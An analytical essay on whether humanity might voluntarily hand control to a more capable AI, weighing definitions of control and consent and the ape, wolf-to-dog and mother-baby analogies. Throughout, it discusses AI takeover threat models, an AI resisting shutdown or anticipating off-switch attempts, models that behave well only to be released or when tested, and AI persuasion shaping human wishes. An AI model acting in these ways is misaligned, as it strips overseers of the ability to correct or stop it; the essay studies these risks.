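# Whether people would hand control to a more capable AI, and what the comparison with other species shows

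## What it would mean to give up control

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), "loss of control" usually means that people can no longer direct or stop AI systems. Most of that writing is about systems that take control against people's wishes. But people might also give control to an AI that makes decisions better, faster or more cheaply than they do. Whether they would depends less on what the AI is like than on what people want, what their competitors do, and how well they understand what they would gain and lose.

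At a banking conference in July 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described how people might give up control to an AI. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025) records his answer to an audience member who asked what keeps him up at night. Altman imagined a future OpenAI model, "ChatGPT-7", so capable that the President of the United States could not do better than follow its recommendations, and could not really understand them either. If Altman himself could not improve on the model's decisions about running OpenAI, he might say "I fully hand it over" and wish it luck. He granted that this could be the right decision in any individual case, but it frightened him because society as a whole would have moved a large part of its decision-making to a system it does not understand.

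Altman had two other fears: an adversary who gets a vastly superhuman AI first, and an AI that refuses to be turned off. An AI that successfully refused would have seized control. The president who follows an AI's recommendations one at a time, until that is simply how the office works, gives up control gradually without ever deciding to. If Altman handed OpenAI to ChatGPT-7, he would be giving up control deliberately. He told the president's story and his own as one, and they may well lead to the same outcome, but a rule against signing a company over to an AI would not prevent the president's gradual loss of control.

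The usual terminology blurs the difference between drifting into a loss of control and giving up control on purpose. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), as summarised in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), divides loss of control into active and passive. In the active kind, AI systems get around or oppose human oversight. In the passive kind, people delegate important decisions because they trust the AI or because competition pushes them to, and the decisions then grow too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. The passive kind describes drift well but hardly covers a transfer that people make knowingly and on purpose.

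In practice, AI seizing power and people handing it over can overlap. The argument that AI will seize power partly assumes that people will first give AI systems a good deal of it. An AI could also persuade people to hand over control. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, an October 2025 episode of Conversations with Tyler, Altman said that accidental persuasion by AI worries him more than an intentional takeover. If a system has shaped the wishes of the people who then empower it, it is hard to call their decision fully voluntary.

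### Formal control, effective control and handover

Altman's president still signs the orders, so he has formal control, the recognised right to make or veto a decision. But he may have lost effective control, the ability to make outcomes follow his own judgement. A constitutional monarch who must assent to every bill has only formal control. When a minister always adopts an adviser's memos, the adviser has effective control without any formal right to decide.

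Delegation means letting another party decide while keeping a usable power to overrule it or take the decision back. Someone who hires a builder has a usable power because they can inspect the wall, stop the payments and find another builder. If they could do none of these things, they would have delegated in name only. Handover, which some authors call "handoff", means letting AI make most important decisions in some domain without routine human review. A handover can still be a delegation if people could step back in effectively.

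Asking an AI for advice does not mean giving up control. Ulf Kristersson, the Swedish prime minister, often consulted AI tools for a second opinion. In an August 2025 opinion column in The Washington Times, Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute called this outsourcing part of his decision-making. But a prime minister who asks an AI what other countries have done, and whether he ought to think the opposite, still makes the decision himself. He would be handing over control if he stopped weighing the answers, and that change would be hard to see from outside. Kendal makes a better point when he says that Swedish voters never agreed to any of this.

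Handovers differ partly in who gives up control. It may be a person, a team, a company, a state, a coalition of states or humanity as a whole. When a team hands over its work, its company can overrule it, and a state can overrule a company. If humanity as a whole hands over control, no higher body can reverse the mistake. A larger body's decision also binds more people who had no part in the choice.

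Handovers also differ in which decisions they cover. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, an essay on what would follow a large handover, separates an AI company's internal decisions, such as research, safety and deployment, from its dealings with governments, the public and charities. A company might hand over either set and keep the other.

People who give up control can also vary in how closely they keep checking the AI's work. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes this as a spectrum. At one end, people treat the AI as a possible enemy and check its work accordingly. At the other, they rely on it for everything and would be in trouble if it turned out to be seeking power for itself. In between, they can defer on some tasks and keep checking others.

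Reversibility is the hardest of these to judge in advance. The essay on civilisational handoff expects that AIs may well return decisions to people after a time, and concludes that people should not dismantle their own decision-making institutions in the meantime. A reader replied that keeping the institutions is not enough, because the people in them can still lose the competence to take back control, since reviewing someone else's solution does not exercise the ability to produce one. There is a little evidence for this in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which cites a clinical study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. The drop was modest, and the study covered one skill in one setting. The clinicians were also still working every day, which people might not be after a full handover.

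### Handing over decisions and handing over trust

In March 2026 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo distinguished two kinds of handover, and *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* adopts his distinction. In a decision handover, AI makes the decisions, though people may still be able to overrule it. In a trust handover, AI could harm people if it chose to, and people rely on it not to.

People already hand over both decisions and trust to AI on a small scale. A programmer who states a goal and accepts whatever code an AI assistant proposes has handed over decisions about how the program works. Another programmer might make every design decision herself and let the assistant write the code. She has still handed over trust if the assistant could plant a security hole that she would never notice.

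Suppose that a government's AI negotiates a treaty with another government's AI. A committee of officials can reject the treaty, but it always approves, because each time it has objected in the past, the AI has convinced it that the objection was mistaken. This is a decision handover, even though everyone involved can truthfully say that humans had the last word. Now suppose that an AI company sets thousands of copies of its best model to guard the company's network and design the next model, while executives continue to choose the strategy. Even if the executives believe they are in charge, they have handed over trust, because they could not stop the copies if the copies were disloyal.

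Before people trust an AI, they need to know that it will not turn on them. To let it make decisions for them, they also need to know that it shares their preferences. An investment manager may be honest and return a client's money on request, yet have a greater appetite for risk than the client. Similarly, an AI could obey every instruction to stop and still, when left to itself, lead a country in a direction its people would not have chosen.

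It is hard to say exactly when a trust handover has occurred. A company's employees could ruin it if they all decided to, yet few people would say that the shareholders have handed themselves over to the staff. Law and wages discourage employees from doing this, and thousands of people find it hard to conspire. It is far from clear whether thousands of copies of one AI model would find it equally hard, so the same reassurance may not apply to them.

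### Two accounts of what people would lose

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three meanings of "disempowerment". Domination is being under another's illegitimate power, where power over someone is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not. Incapacitation is losing the capacity to build a flourishing life, with food, shelter, friends and something worth doing. Disenfranchisement is humanity losing its influence over the shape of civilisation. People could be disenfranchised without being dominated or incapacitated. Bales imagines humans keeping most of the Earth's resources and living well, while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy and decide what becomes of it.

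Consent affects whether power is illegitimate. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, in which an honourable basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players have agreed to this and the coach uses the power for their good, so it would be odd to call them disempowered. Bales stays mostly neutral on what makes power illegitimate, but leans towards the view that power exercised for the holder's own ends is domination even when it happens to benefit the people under it. It seems to follow that if people agreed to hand control to an AI that acted for their sake, this would not be domination. It could still be disenfranchisement, since an AI might control more than a coach does, and people might not be able to leave its control the way players can leave a team.

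He also notes a stricter standard, which he attributes to the philosopher Philip Pettit. Under it, the ability to control people illegitimately is enough, whether or not anyone uses it. A large trust handover comes very close to giving an AI that ability, so the AI's good behaviour would not settle the matter by this standard.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that people who write about losing control seldom define control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, whose outcome is not a foregone conclusion, and reliably achieve them. Their concern is people's control over their own affairs. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), is instead about control over a model, and refers to humans "losing the ability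 to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

On their account this takes four things:

- the ability to set goals and to change them later;
- a working loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do and acting on it;
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way (they take the term "requisite variety" from cybernetics, the study of regulation and feedback);
- lower-level goals that serve the higher ones.

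Whether control is gained or lost also depends on whose control is meant and over which decisions. A company may gain control while its employees lose it, and a person may lose control over small matters but keep it over large ones.

The two accounts differ first over whether an AI has to gain power. Bales assumes that AI systems seek power and get it, and asks what would then happen to people. In Chin and colleagues' account, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence lose some of their control over the administration of justice, and no one else gains that control.

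Chin and colleagues also disagree with Bales about Altman's president. By Chin and colleagues' definition, he seems to be in control if he set the goals, can still change them, and the AI reliably achieves them, much as a delivery company is in control although other people drive its trucks. He would lose control once the AI's recommendations began to determine what he wanted as well as how to get it, which they count as one way AI can cause a loss of control. Bales writes that AI that steers civilisation by shaping what people prefer raises similar issues but is not disenfranchisement. Chin and colleagues' account is more useful for studying handover, because Altman was describing an adviser that nobody can out-argue. Bales's vocabulary is better for the collective question, because asking people only whether they are getting what they want can easily miss a world in which every individual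 sets and achieves modest goals but no human has any say in where civilisation is heading.

### What "voluntary" would require

People who say that humanity might hand over control "voluntarily" rarely specify what that would require. Consent to surgery means little if the surgeon hid what the operation involves, if there was no other treatment to choose, or if the patient could not have changed her mind. Similarly, a handover would be fully voluntary only if people knew what they were giving up, had a real alternative, and could withdraw. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes autonomy as requiring that people hold values that are their own rather than the product of manipulation or deception, have the opportunity, ability and freedom to act on their choices, and have the competence to understand and plan.

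Consenting to give up control requires less knowledge than it might seem. Patients consent to surgery they do not understand, based on the surgeon's record and a fair description of the risks. Altman's president could similarly consent to hand control to an AI whose reasoning he cannot follow. He would need to know which decisions he would no longer make in practice, how hard it would be to take them back, and what the AI could do to him if it were not what it seemed. The last is difficult to know, because an AI that meant harm would have reason to hide it.

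Giving up control shows what people prefer only if they had a workable alternative. At the same conference, Altman recalled financial institutions telling him that a bank that refused to adopt AI might not survive against a new bank built on it from the start. Those banks were buying tools, not giving up control of themselves, but the same pressure would apply if they were deciding whether to give up control. Altman also said that he considers ChatGPT a better diagnostician than most doctors, but still does not want to entrust his medical fate to it with no human doctor involved. He can act on that preference because he has a doctor. In much of the developing world, he pointed out, the alternative to a ChatGPT doctor is no doctor at all. Someone in that position who accepts the AI is choosing sensibly, but their choice doesn't show whether they would rather have a human in charge.

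Unlike surgery, a handover of control can outlast the people who agreed to it, which makes withdrawal a problem. Their children would inherit the arrangement and, if people had lost the skills to manage without the AI, would have no practical way to refuse it.

Even if every person's choice meets all of these conditions, the combined result may be one that nobody chose. Suppose 100 banks can each hand their lending decisions to an AI and gain 5 units of profit. Each handover also makes the financial system a little harder for people to understand and correct, which costs every bank 0.1 units, including the one that adopts. Adopting therefore leaves a bank 4.9 units better off whatever the others do, so all 100 adopt. Each bank then gains 5 units but loses 10 (100 times 0.1), which leaves it 5 units worse off than if none had adopted. No bank made a mistake, and preventing this outcome would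 have taken an agreement among all of them or a regulator.

People could give up control even without competing with one another. Altman worried about young people who say they will do whatever ChatGPT tells them. They are not racing one another, and the advice may be excellent for each of them. But when millions of people let the same few systems make their decisions, those systems gain an influence over a whole generation that no one voted on. Such influence is not necessarily bad. Nobody chose the English language or the price of wheat, and people manage with both. But people can keep changing a language by the way they speak it, and it is unclear whether they could keep changing a society whose decisions they no longer make.

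There are three competing views of where this leads. The first is that people will hand over control gradually as AI replaces them in many small steps, which requires no coordinated seizure of power. Proponents of this view call the process gradual disempowerment. The second is that people will keep control because they want humans to answer for the decisions that matter to them, and will use law, custom and their own choices to insist on it. The third is that people should hand over control deliberately, either because events will move too fast for human judgement or because philosophically reflective AIs are more likely to get the important moral questions right. Forethought has published an argument for the claim about moral questions.

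## The comparison with apes and humans

Chimpanzees and gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival now depends mostly on what people do. Writers on AI risk often use this as a warning that if AI surpasses people in capability by as much as people surpass apes, people may end up in the apes' position. The comparison is decent evidence about power but much weaker evidence about what people would agree to, because apes never agreed to human control.

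### From the off switch to the second species

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the comparison in a 2015 TED talk, which Amara's *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* reproduces in full. He showed his audience Kanzi, an ape who had mastered 200 word-symbols, next to the physicist Edward Witten. He said their brains are basically the same, though Witten's is a little larger and may have some advantages in its wiring. Only 250,000 generations separate the two from their last common ancestor. Bostrom argued that these minor changes took our ancestors from using broken-off branches to building intercontinental missiles, and that the fate of apes therefore depends more on what humans do than on what apes do.

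Bostrom then considered the reply that people could shut off an AI that misbehaved, and gave two reasons to doubt it. People might by then depend on the system, as they do on the Internet, which has no obvious off switch. The AI could also anticipate the attempt. Humans have an off switch too, he said, miming being choked, but neither the chimpanzees nor the Neanderthals "flicked the off switch to humanity", because humans anticipate threats and plan around them. A superintelligent AI would be much better at that than humans are.

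Chimpanzees illustrate only the second of these reasons, because they did not choose to rely on humans and then find that they could not manage without them. Bostrom's remark about the Internet concerns a dependence that people build up through their own choices, which is much closer to handing over control.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called this worry the gorilla problem in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In a passage quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, he defines it as whether humans can "maintain their supremacy and autonomy" alongside machines of substantially greater intelligence. Gorillas, he writes, have essentially no future beyond the one humans allow them. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on the book, he writes that people could no more "just switch off" such a machine than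 they could beat AlphaGo, the champion Go-playing program, by just putting stones on the right squares.

In 2020 the researcher Richard Ngo called this the "second species" argument and tried to strengthen it in *AGI safety from first principles*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs about as well as humans across a wide range of tasks.) The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a one-sentence version in his 2024 essay *Gentleness and the artificial Other*: "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." He uses the line when he has only two sentences to explain AI risk, and he says its logic is very far from airtight.

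AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a wiki page from a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, sets the argument out as premises. In slightly simplified form:

1. Humans control what happens to other animals mainly because humans have superior cognitive abilities.
2. If something else appeared with abilities superior to those of humans, humans would lose control of the future to it.
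3. AI will have such abilities.
4. So humans will lose control of the future to AI.

The wiki page adds that the future would then lose most of its value. This does not follow from the premises, because a future under AI control could be good or bad depending on what the AI does. Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, drop this claim and conclude only that AI will dominate humans.

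Ngo's version relies less on the comparison with animals. He argues that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, that these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale, long-term goals, that those goals will by default conflict with what people want, and that the AIs would gain control of humanity's future. He is most confident that people will build them. Assuming the steps before each one hold, he is next most confident that the AIs would gain control, then that their goals would conflict with ours, and least confident that they would have large-scale goals of their own. The comparison with apes is relevant mainly to the step about gaining control, and it doesn't show what an AI would want.

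### What happened to the apes

As Russell writes, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally created the lineage leading to humans. Those ancestors were also our own, and no living ape species gave rise to ours. According to *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees*, the last common ancestor of humans, chimpanzees and bonobos lived around 6 million years ago, and chimpanzees and bonobos split around 2 million years ago. The gorilla line branched off before either split. Chimpanzees are therefore our cousins and did not invent humans, even by accident. Their line has been evolving for exactly as long as ours since the two separated.

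For most of those 6 million years, an observer would have had little reason to expect the hominins, the species on the human side of the split, to become dominant. By about 4 million years ago some of them walked upright, but their brains were not much larger than a chimpanzee's. Hominins were using sharp stone tools by 2.6 million years ago, and perhaps well before. Over the next 2 million years, their brains roughly tripled in size. Later hominins learned to control fire, and *Homo sapiens* appeared around 300,000 years ago. Even then, our species lived in small foraging bands for almost its entire history and began farming only about 12,000 years ago.

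There are at most a few hundred thousand wild chimpanzees today, and more than 8 billion people. In assessments from 2016 to 2018, the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the main list of threatened species, classed chimpanzees and bonobos as endangered, and every species of gorilla and orangutan as critically endangered. Diseases, some caught from humans, kill many apes. People also hunt apes for meat and clear their forests for farms, timber and mines, though hardly any of these people are trying to get rid of apes.

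People have also helped some apes recover. In the Virunga volcanoes of central Africa, only about 250 mountain gorillas were left in the early 1980s, but a census in 2015 and 2016 found just over 600. Rangers had protected them from poachers, vets had treated the sick and injured, and tourists had paid to see them. These gorillas are doing better because the people with power over them chose to help, but the gorillas themselves have no more control over their future than those whose forests people cut down.

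The apes never controlled hominins, so they had no control to give up. As far as anyone can tell from the fossils, early hominins did not depend on the ancestors of chimpanzees for food, protection or permission. The change took hundreds of thousands of generations, too slow for any ape to notice in its lifetime or foresee the outcome. A voluntary handover requires knowledge, alternatives and a means of withdrawal. The apes had none of these, and they never made a decision to hand over control.

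When Bostrom says that the chimpanzees "certainly had reasons" to stop humanity, he must mean that stopping it would have been good for them. That doesn't imply that any chimpanzee was aware of such a reason. People who discuss whether to build more capable AI are already in a different position, because they are aware of their reasons.

The Neanderthals in Bostrom's question are a harder case. They made tools, used fire and could presumably recognise a rival band. They disappeared around 40,000 years ago, after *Homo sapiens* had spread into their territory, and researchers still disagree about why. The two groups also had children together, so they cannot be neatly divided into winners and losers. But there is no sign that Neanderthals put the newcomers in charge of anything, so their case does not help with the question of consent either.

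### Does intelligence produce dominance?

The first premise is false as a general rule about animals. In most of nature, a more intelligent species leaves the others roughly as they were. AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths, but it is not clear that they have dominated moths in any sense. Elephants would not know how to get rid of moths and would gain nothing from trying.

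The argument can still work without the general rule. Perhaps intelligence makes little difference to a species' power until the species can accumulate knowledge over generations, and an enormous difference after that. Elephants would be below that threshold and humans above it. I think this is the best way to save the premise, but the premise then rests on a single case. Humans differ from other animals in many ways, and we can't tell from one case which of these differences an AI would need to share.

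AI Impacts also objects that "cognitive abilities" is too broad a term. A calculator does arithmetic better than any human but doesn't dominate anyone. Russell says that the calculator argument hardly merits refutation, but he does answer a more careful version from Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*. Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for strings of digits, but that this does them little good.

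Russell is right that AI could end up in charge without beating people at everything. But his example also shows that a species can be ahead in something important and gain no power from it. AI might similarly surpass people in many abilities and still lack one it needs to gain power. Ngo suggests that one requirement may be a drive rather than an ability. He writes that human success also depended on a relentless drive to survive and thrive, without which our intelligence would have achieved nothing. An AI need not have that drive, though people who expect AI to seek power argue that it would acquire something similar while pursuing other goals.

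Another problem is that "dominance" in the second premise covers very different outcomes. Grace and Young note that powerful countries arguably control weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonised countries eventually became independent. This is a fair objection to inferring extinction directly from a gap in power. It is less reassuring about control, since colonised peoples often lost control of their affairs for generations. They also had advantages that gorillas lack. They could learn whatever the colonisers knew, withhold labour the colonisers needed, and argue their case to the colonisers' own voters. Whether people could do the same with AI depends on how large the gap becomes. If AI could do all the work and people could not follow its reasoning, they would lose the first two advantages.

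### Culture and cooperation

Humans are physically weaker than gorillas, elephants and tigers, and Transpolitica explains our control over them by technology, strength of numbers and cunning. Only cunning belongs to the individual, and it would be of limited use alone. A person who had no weapon or companions and had never been taught anything would probably lose to a tiger.

People 100,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours but posed little threat to gorillas as a species. People today do threaten the species, and the main change since then is what people have inherited from one another: crops, metals, guns, roads, markets and governments. Bostrom's direct comparison of Kanzi's brain with Witten's is therefore misleading. Witten did not work out physics from scratch, and if he had grown up alone in a forest, he would not have invented writing or missiles.

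The best-known experimental evidence comes from the psychologist Esther Herrmann and her colleagues, who in 2007 compared children, chimpanzees and orangutans on the same 16 tasks. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as finding hidden food, comparing quantities or picking the right tool. Others were social, such as learning a solution by watching someone or working out what a person was trying to do. The children were two and a half years old, too young for school to have made much difference. According to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, no one in comparative psychology had tested a larger sample of great apes.

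On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees did about equally well, even though the chimpanzees were on average 10 years old. On the social tasks, the children did much better than both kinds of ape. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that Herrmann and her colleagues concluded that these results did not support the general intelligence hypothesis, under which humans would do better on both kinds of task. They proposed instead that humans have special skills for learning from and communicating with others, which let children learn what their group already knows.

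These results fit the view that humans gained their power through culture, but they do not establish it. Two-year-olds have no power over chimpanzees, so the experiment measured abilities from early in human development, not the ones adults use to run the world. The children also had an advantage on the social tasks because the experimenters were human. It is also unclear how well the test battery measures intelligence. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave it to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to find that the monkeys performed largely like apes. The raven study found that ravens did too. If the battery hardly separates chimpanzees from baboons or ravens, similar scores for chimpanzees and toddlers may be weak evidence that their intelligence is similar.

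Most people would agree that individual intelligence is not enough to gain control. In his chapter on control, Ngo points out that one modern human could not take over the Stone Age world. A time traveller might know that antibiotics and rifles are possible, but she would have no factory to make them in and no one who spoke her language. The people around her would be better at almost everything needed to survive the winter. Similarly, a single AI somewhat more intelligent than any person might not gain much control by itself.

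But AI systems would not have to act alone. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo told Filan that a trained model is very cheap to copy, so the first AGI would soon become many. He also thinks people underrate how much human intelligence is spread across many individuals through culture. He imagines 10,000 of the best scientists and engineers thinking 1,000 times faster than normal, with computers sped up to match. In one year they would each do 1,000 years' worth of thinking, or 10 million researcher-years in total. Although he grants that they would have trouble dealing with a physical world that had not sped up, such a group looks more like a civilisation than a lone time traveller.

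Unlike chimpanzees, AI also has access to human culture, because language models learn from a large part of what people have written. The objection from culture therefore weakens the argument less than it first seems to. Grace and Young's version of the first premise already allows for this objection by attributing human dominance to "superior cognitive and coordination abilities". This makes the first premise more plausible, but the premise about AI must then claim that AIs would be better than people at working together as well as at thinking. Being able to copy an AI worker does not guarantee that the copies would form a well-run organisation.

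Human power depends on physical resources as well as knowledge. AI systems run on chips, electricity and buildings that people make, supply and pay for. To get the kind of collective power that humans have over apes, AIs would need to control mines, factories, money and armed forces, or at least have a great deal of influence over the people who run them. AIs could take that control, or people could give it to them. Hominins did not have to get control of resources from apes in either way, because apes controlled nothing that hominins needed.

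### People build AI, and apes did not build people

I think the most important difference is that people build AI, while no ape had any influence over what hominins would be like. Carlsmith mentions this difference when he discusses a similar analogy, in which people learn that aliens are on their way to Earth. With AI, he notes, "we get to build the aliens". Developers choose what an AI learns from and which behaviour to reward. They can test the result, discard it and try again, and they decide whether to release it. If apes had had this control over early humans, they could have kept only the ones that were good to apes, much as people did when they bred dogs from wolves.

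How much this difference matters depends on how precisely developers can shape what they build. Grace and Young describe developers starting with a random system and repeatedly modifying it towards the behaviour they want, without understanding the mechanisms that the finished system uses. Suppose that two such systems behave identically in every test, one because it cares about the people it works for and the other because it has learned that behaving well gets it released. The developers would have rewarded both equally, so although they designed the training, they did not choose between the two motives and may not know which one they got.

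Tests on a weak AI can also fail to show how a stronger one would behave. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make people smile. While it is weak, it amuses them. Once it is powerful enough, it finds that electrodes in their facial muscles work better. He calls this a cartoon example, and it assumes that the AI pursues a single goal literally, which may not be true of every system. But the general difficulty remains without that assumption, because people cannot give an AI the power to overthrow them just to see whether it would.

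None of this makes people as helpless as the apes were. Grace and Young point out that people have long built technology on biological products without knowing in much detail how they work. Bakers used yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew what it was. They learned from results, and developers can do the same with far better instruments. The analogy fails if the AI understands that it is being tested because, unlike yeast, it could then change its behavior to do well on the test.

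The people who use the ape comparison mostly accept that design matters, which is why they make the comparison. Bostrom told his audience he was fairly optimistic that people could build an AI that learns what they value and is motivated to pursue it. Russell wants to replace what he calls the standard model of AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective, and describes the risks as neither minimal nor insuperable. Both think people can avoid the gorillas' fate and should use the opportunity, which gorillas never had, to design the more capable being.

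A few companies do most of the shaping of AI, under whatever rules their governments impose. A farmer in Bolivia has about as much say in how the next model turns out as a gorilla had in human evolution, although he can vote for a government that might try to influence the outcome. Whether or not those companies build an AI that takes good care of people, most of humanity will have had no part in the decision.

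### What the apes can tell us about consent

Even if the objections are correct, when one party becomes vastly more powerful than another, the weaker party's future comes to depend on what the stronger one does. This is true of the gorillas that people protect as well as the ones they displace. If people willingly gave AI that much power and could not take it back, they would depend on it just as completely as if it had seized power.

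The comparison with apes gives no evidence about whether people would willingly hand control to a more capable AI. Apes neither accepted nor refused human rule, so their fate does not show whether weaker parties tend to accept such rule or whether a refusal would have worked. In a caption to a picture of an orangutan, Grace and Young ask whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans "if they had had the choice". To learn about consent, we would need a case in which the weaker party did have the choice.

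No real apes were ever offered human help in exchange for control over their lives. People considering an AI's help are in a position much more like that of an imaginary troop of chimpanzees that can understand such an offer from a group of early humans. The humans will keep leopards away, treat the sick and bring fruit in the dry season. In return, they will decide where the troop lives and how large it grows. The troop can try the arrangement for a year. Some of the chimpanzees are hungry, a neighbouring troop has already accepted and is growing stronger, and the older ones remember that the humans have been reliable so far. We could learn something from the troop's decision about how a weaker party weighs comfort and safety against control.

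The comparison also leaves out persuasion. Humans did not need to win the apes over, but AI systems will spend much of their time talking to people. Carlsmith expects some of them to be funny, lively and gracious, at least when they need to be. He expects sufficiently advanced ones to understand a person better than a friend or therapist does. He contrasts this with Timothy Treadwell, an activist who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska. Treadwell loved the bears and believed he had a bond with them. He refused to put an electric fence around his camp or, in later years, to use bear spray. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend.

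Unlike the apes, Treadwell chose to rely on the goodwill of animals he knew were stronger than he was, even though he had ways to protect himself. He made this trust handover because he misread the bears. They had done nothing to mislead him, but Carlsmith warns that AI systems will have been trained to seem human-like and may have reasons to seem more human-like than they are.

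## Other species that came under another's power

Some wolves may have chosen to live near people, much as Timothy Treadwell chose to live among bears. They found food near human camps, and people now control the lives of many of their descendants, dogs. Of all relationships between real species, this one is probably most like giving up control in return for help.

### How wolves became dogs

The leading explanation of how wolves were domesticated, which *Commensalism or Cross-Species Adoption?* reviews critically, is that they came to scavenge the carcasses and other waste hunter-gatherers left around their seasonal camps. The wolves came occasionally at first and later more or less permanently, and people tolerated them. According to *The founder sociality hypothesis*, proposals of this kind hold that calm wolves did better than aggressive or jumpy ones because they could feed near people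 without being attacked. Over many generations, the wolves around the camps grew bolder. People then noticed that these animals warned them of danger and tracked game well, and began to feed and protect the most useful ones, which amounted to unplanned selective breeding.

*The human-initiated model of wolf domestication* offers a rival explanation in which the wolves had no part in the decision. It argues that people took pups from dens and raised them as companions. *The Role of Socialisation in the Taming and Management of Wild Dingoes* puts the pups' age in this model at about 8 to 10 days, when wolves' eyes are usually still closed. People also may not have tolerated adult wolves at all. *Excess protein enabled dog domestication during severe Ice Age winters* points out that humans and wolves competed for prey, so people would very likely have killed wolves in lean times.

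The timing of dog domestication doesn't settle whether people intended it. *Rapid evolution of prehistoric dogs from wolves by natural and sexual selection* finds strong evidence of human selection only from about 15,000 years ago, and describes the causes of change in the 15,000 years before that as disputed. In its computer simulation, dogs evolve quickly through natural selection and the wolves' own choice of mates. Domestication could therefore have started without anyone intending it, but this doesn't show that it did.

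The wolves that began living with people have far more descendants today than the wolves that stayed wild. There are perhaps 700 million to 1 billion dogs and 200,000 to 250,000 grey wolves, or at least a few thousand dogs for every wolf. Dogs also got a fairly steady supply of food. People wiped out the wolves of Britain and Japan.

In return, many of them lost control of their reproduction. Breeders decide which pedigree dogs mate, and owners neuter pets they don't want to breed from. Vets deliver most English bulldog litters by caesarean section, because people have bred the dogs to have heads too large for an easy birth. The dogs that live closest to people have generally lost the most control. Most of the world's dogs roam free in villages and towns, where they live largely on human leftovers and choose their own mates.

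Even if wolves approached the camps by themselves, they did not consent to domestication. Suppose that 1 wolf in 100 near a camp tolerates people, that pups inherit this tolerance, and that tolerant wolves raise 10% more surviving young than wary ones. After 50 generations, slightly more than half of the wolves will be tolerant. This happens because wary wolves leave fewer descendants, without any wolf changing its mind or agreeing to anything. A wolf that ate at a camp was choosing a meal, and could not have known that people might eventually breed its descendants into bulldogs.

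A dog's fondness for its owner does not show that its wolf ancestors would have approved of domestication, because selection produced the fondness along with the dependence. If people handed control to AI and their great-grandchildren were content with the result, that contentment would likewise be weak evidence that those who handed over control would have approved, particularly if AI had helped raise the great-grandchildren.

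The wolves that first lived alongside people could still leave. Some dogs can too. Dingoes descend from dogs that people brought to Australia thousands of years ago, and they have lived wild there ever since. A population of bulldogs probably could not survive in the wild. Bulldogs lost the ability to leave so gradually that no generation would have noticed.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if computers got control, people might never get it back, and that "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, quotes the remark and objects that even a kind owner's pet depends on the owner's will. He also expects that people in this position would work to please AI, as cats and dogs do to get fed. Minsky was describing what might happen after computers got control, so his remark does not bear on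 whether people would give it to them.

### The mother and the baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, said at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that the only model we have of a more intelligent thing under the control of a less intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby". He proposed that developers stop trying to dominate AI and give it "maternal instincts" instead (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*).

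In an interview with Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, Hinton explained how a baby controls its mother. She can't bear the sound of it crying, her hormones reward her for looking after it, and she genuinely cares about it. An AI that could rewrite its own code could delete such an instinct, but Hinton thinks it would not want to. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports that he compared such an AI, at a science festival in October 2026, to a mother who may long to sleep while her baby cries but would not wish the instinct away, because she knows the baby would suffer. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* quotes him calling the proposal "the best I can do here, so far".

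A baby controls very little, which is a problem for the example. Its cry can get its mother out of bed at night, but she decides what it eats, where it lives and which language it hears. If it grabs a pair of scissors, she will take them away even if it screams. It can prompt her to act on her aims, but it has no say in what those aims are. Nor did it choose her instincts, which evolved because mothers who responded to their babies had more children who survived.

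In *Should we align AI with maternal instinct*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, a mother of two also doubts that babies control their mothers. She adds that the instinct sometimes gives way to exhaustion and that some mothers disguise domination as care. One reader replied that mothers have preferences about what their children become and shape them to match. Another suggested that house cats are a better example than babies, since they got humans to look after them largely by exploiting the same instinct. Cats are a good example of a species getting care from a stronger one, but owners in Britain and the United States neuter most of their cats, which suggests that the cats are not in control.

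People would have a great advantage over babies, because they would choose the mother's instincts. This would give them real control, but only beforehand, as with writing a will. Once the AI was powerful enough to ignore them, they could not correct a mistake in what they had asked for. They would also stay dependent on it permanently, whereas human children usually grow up to do without their mothers.

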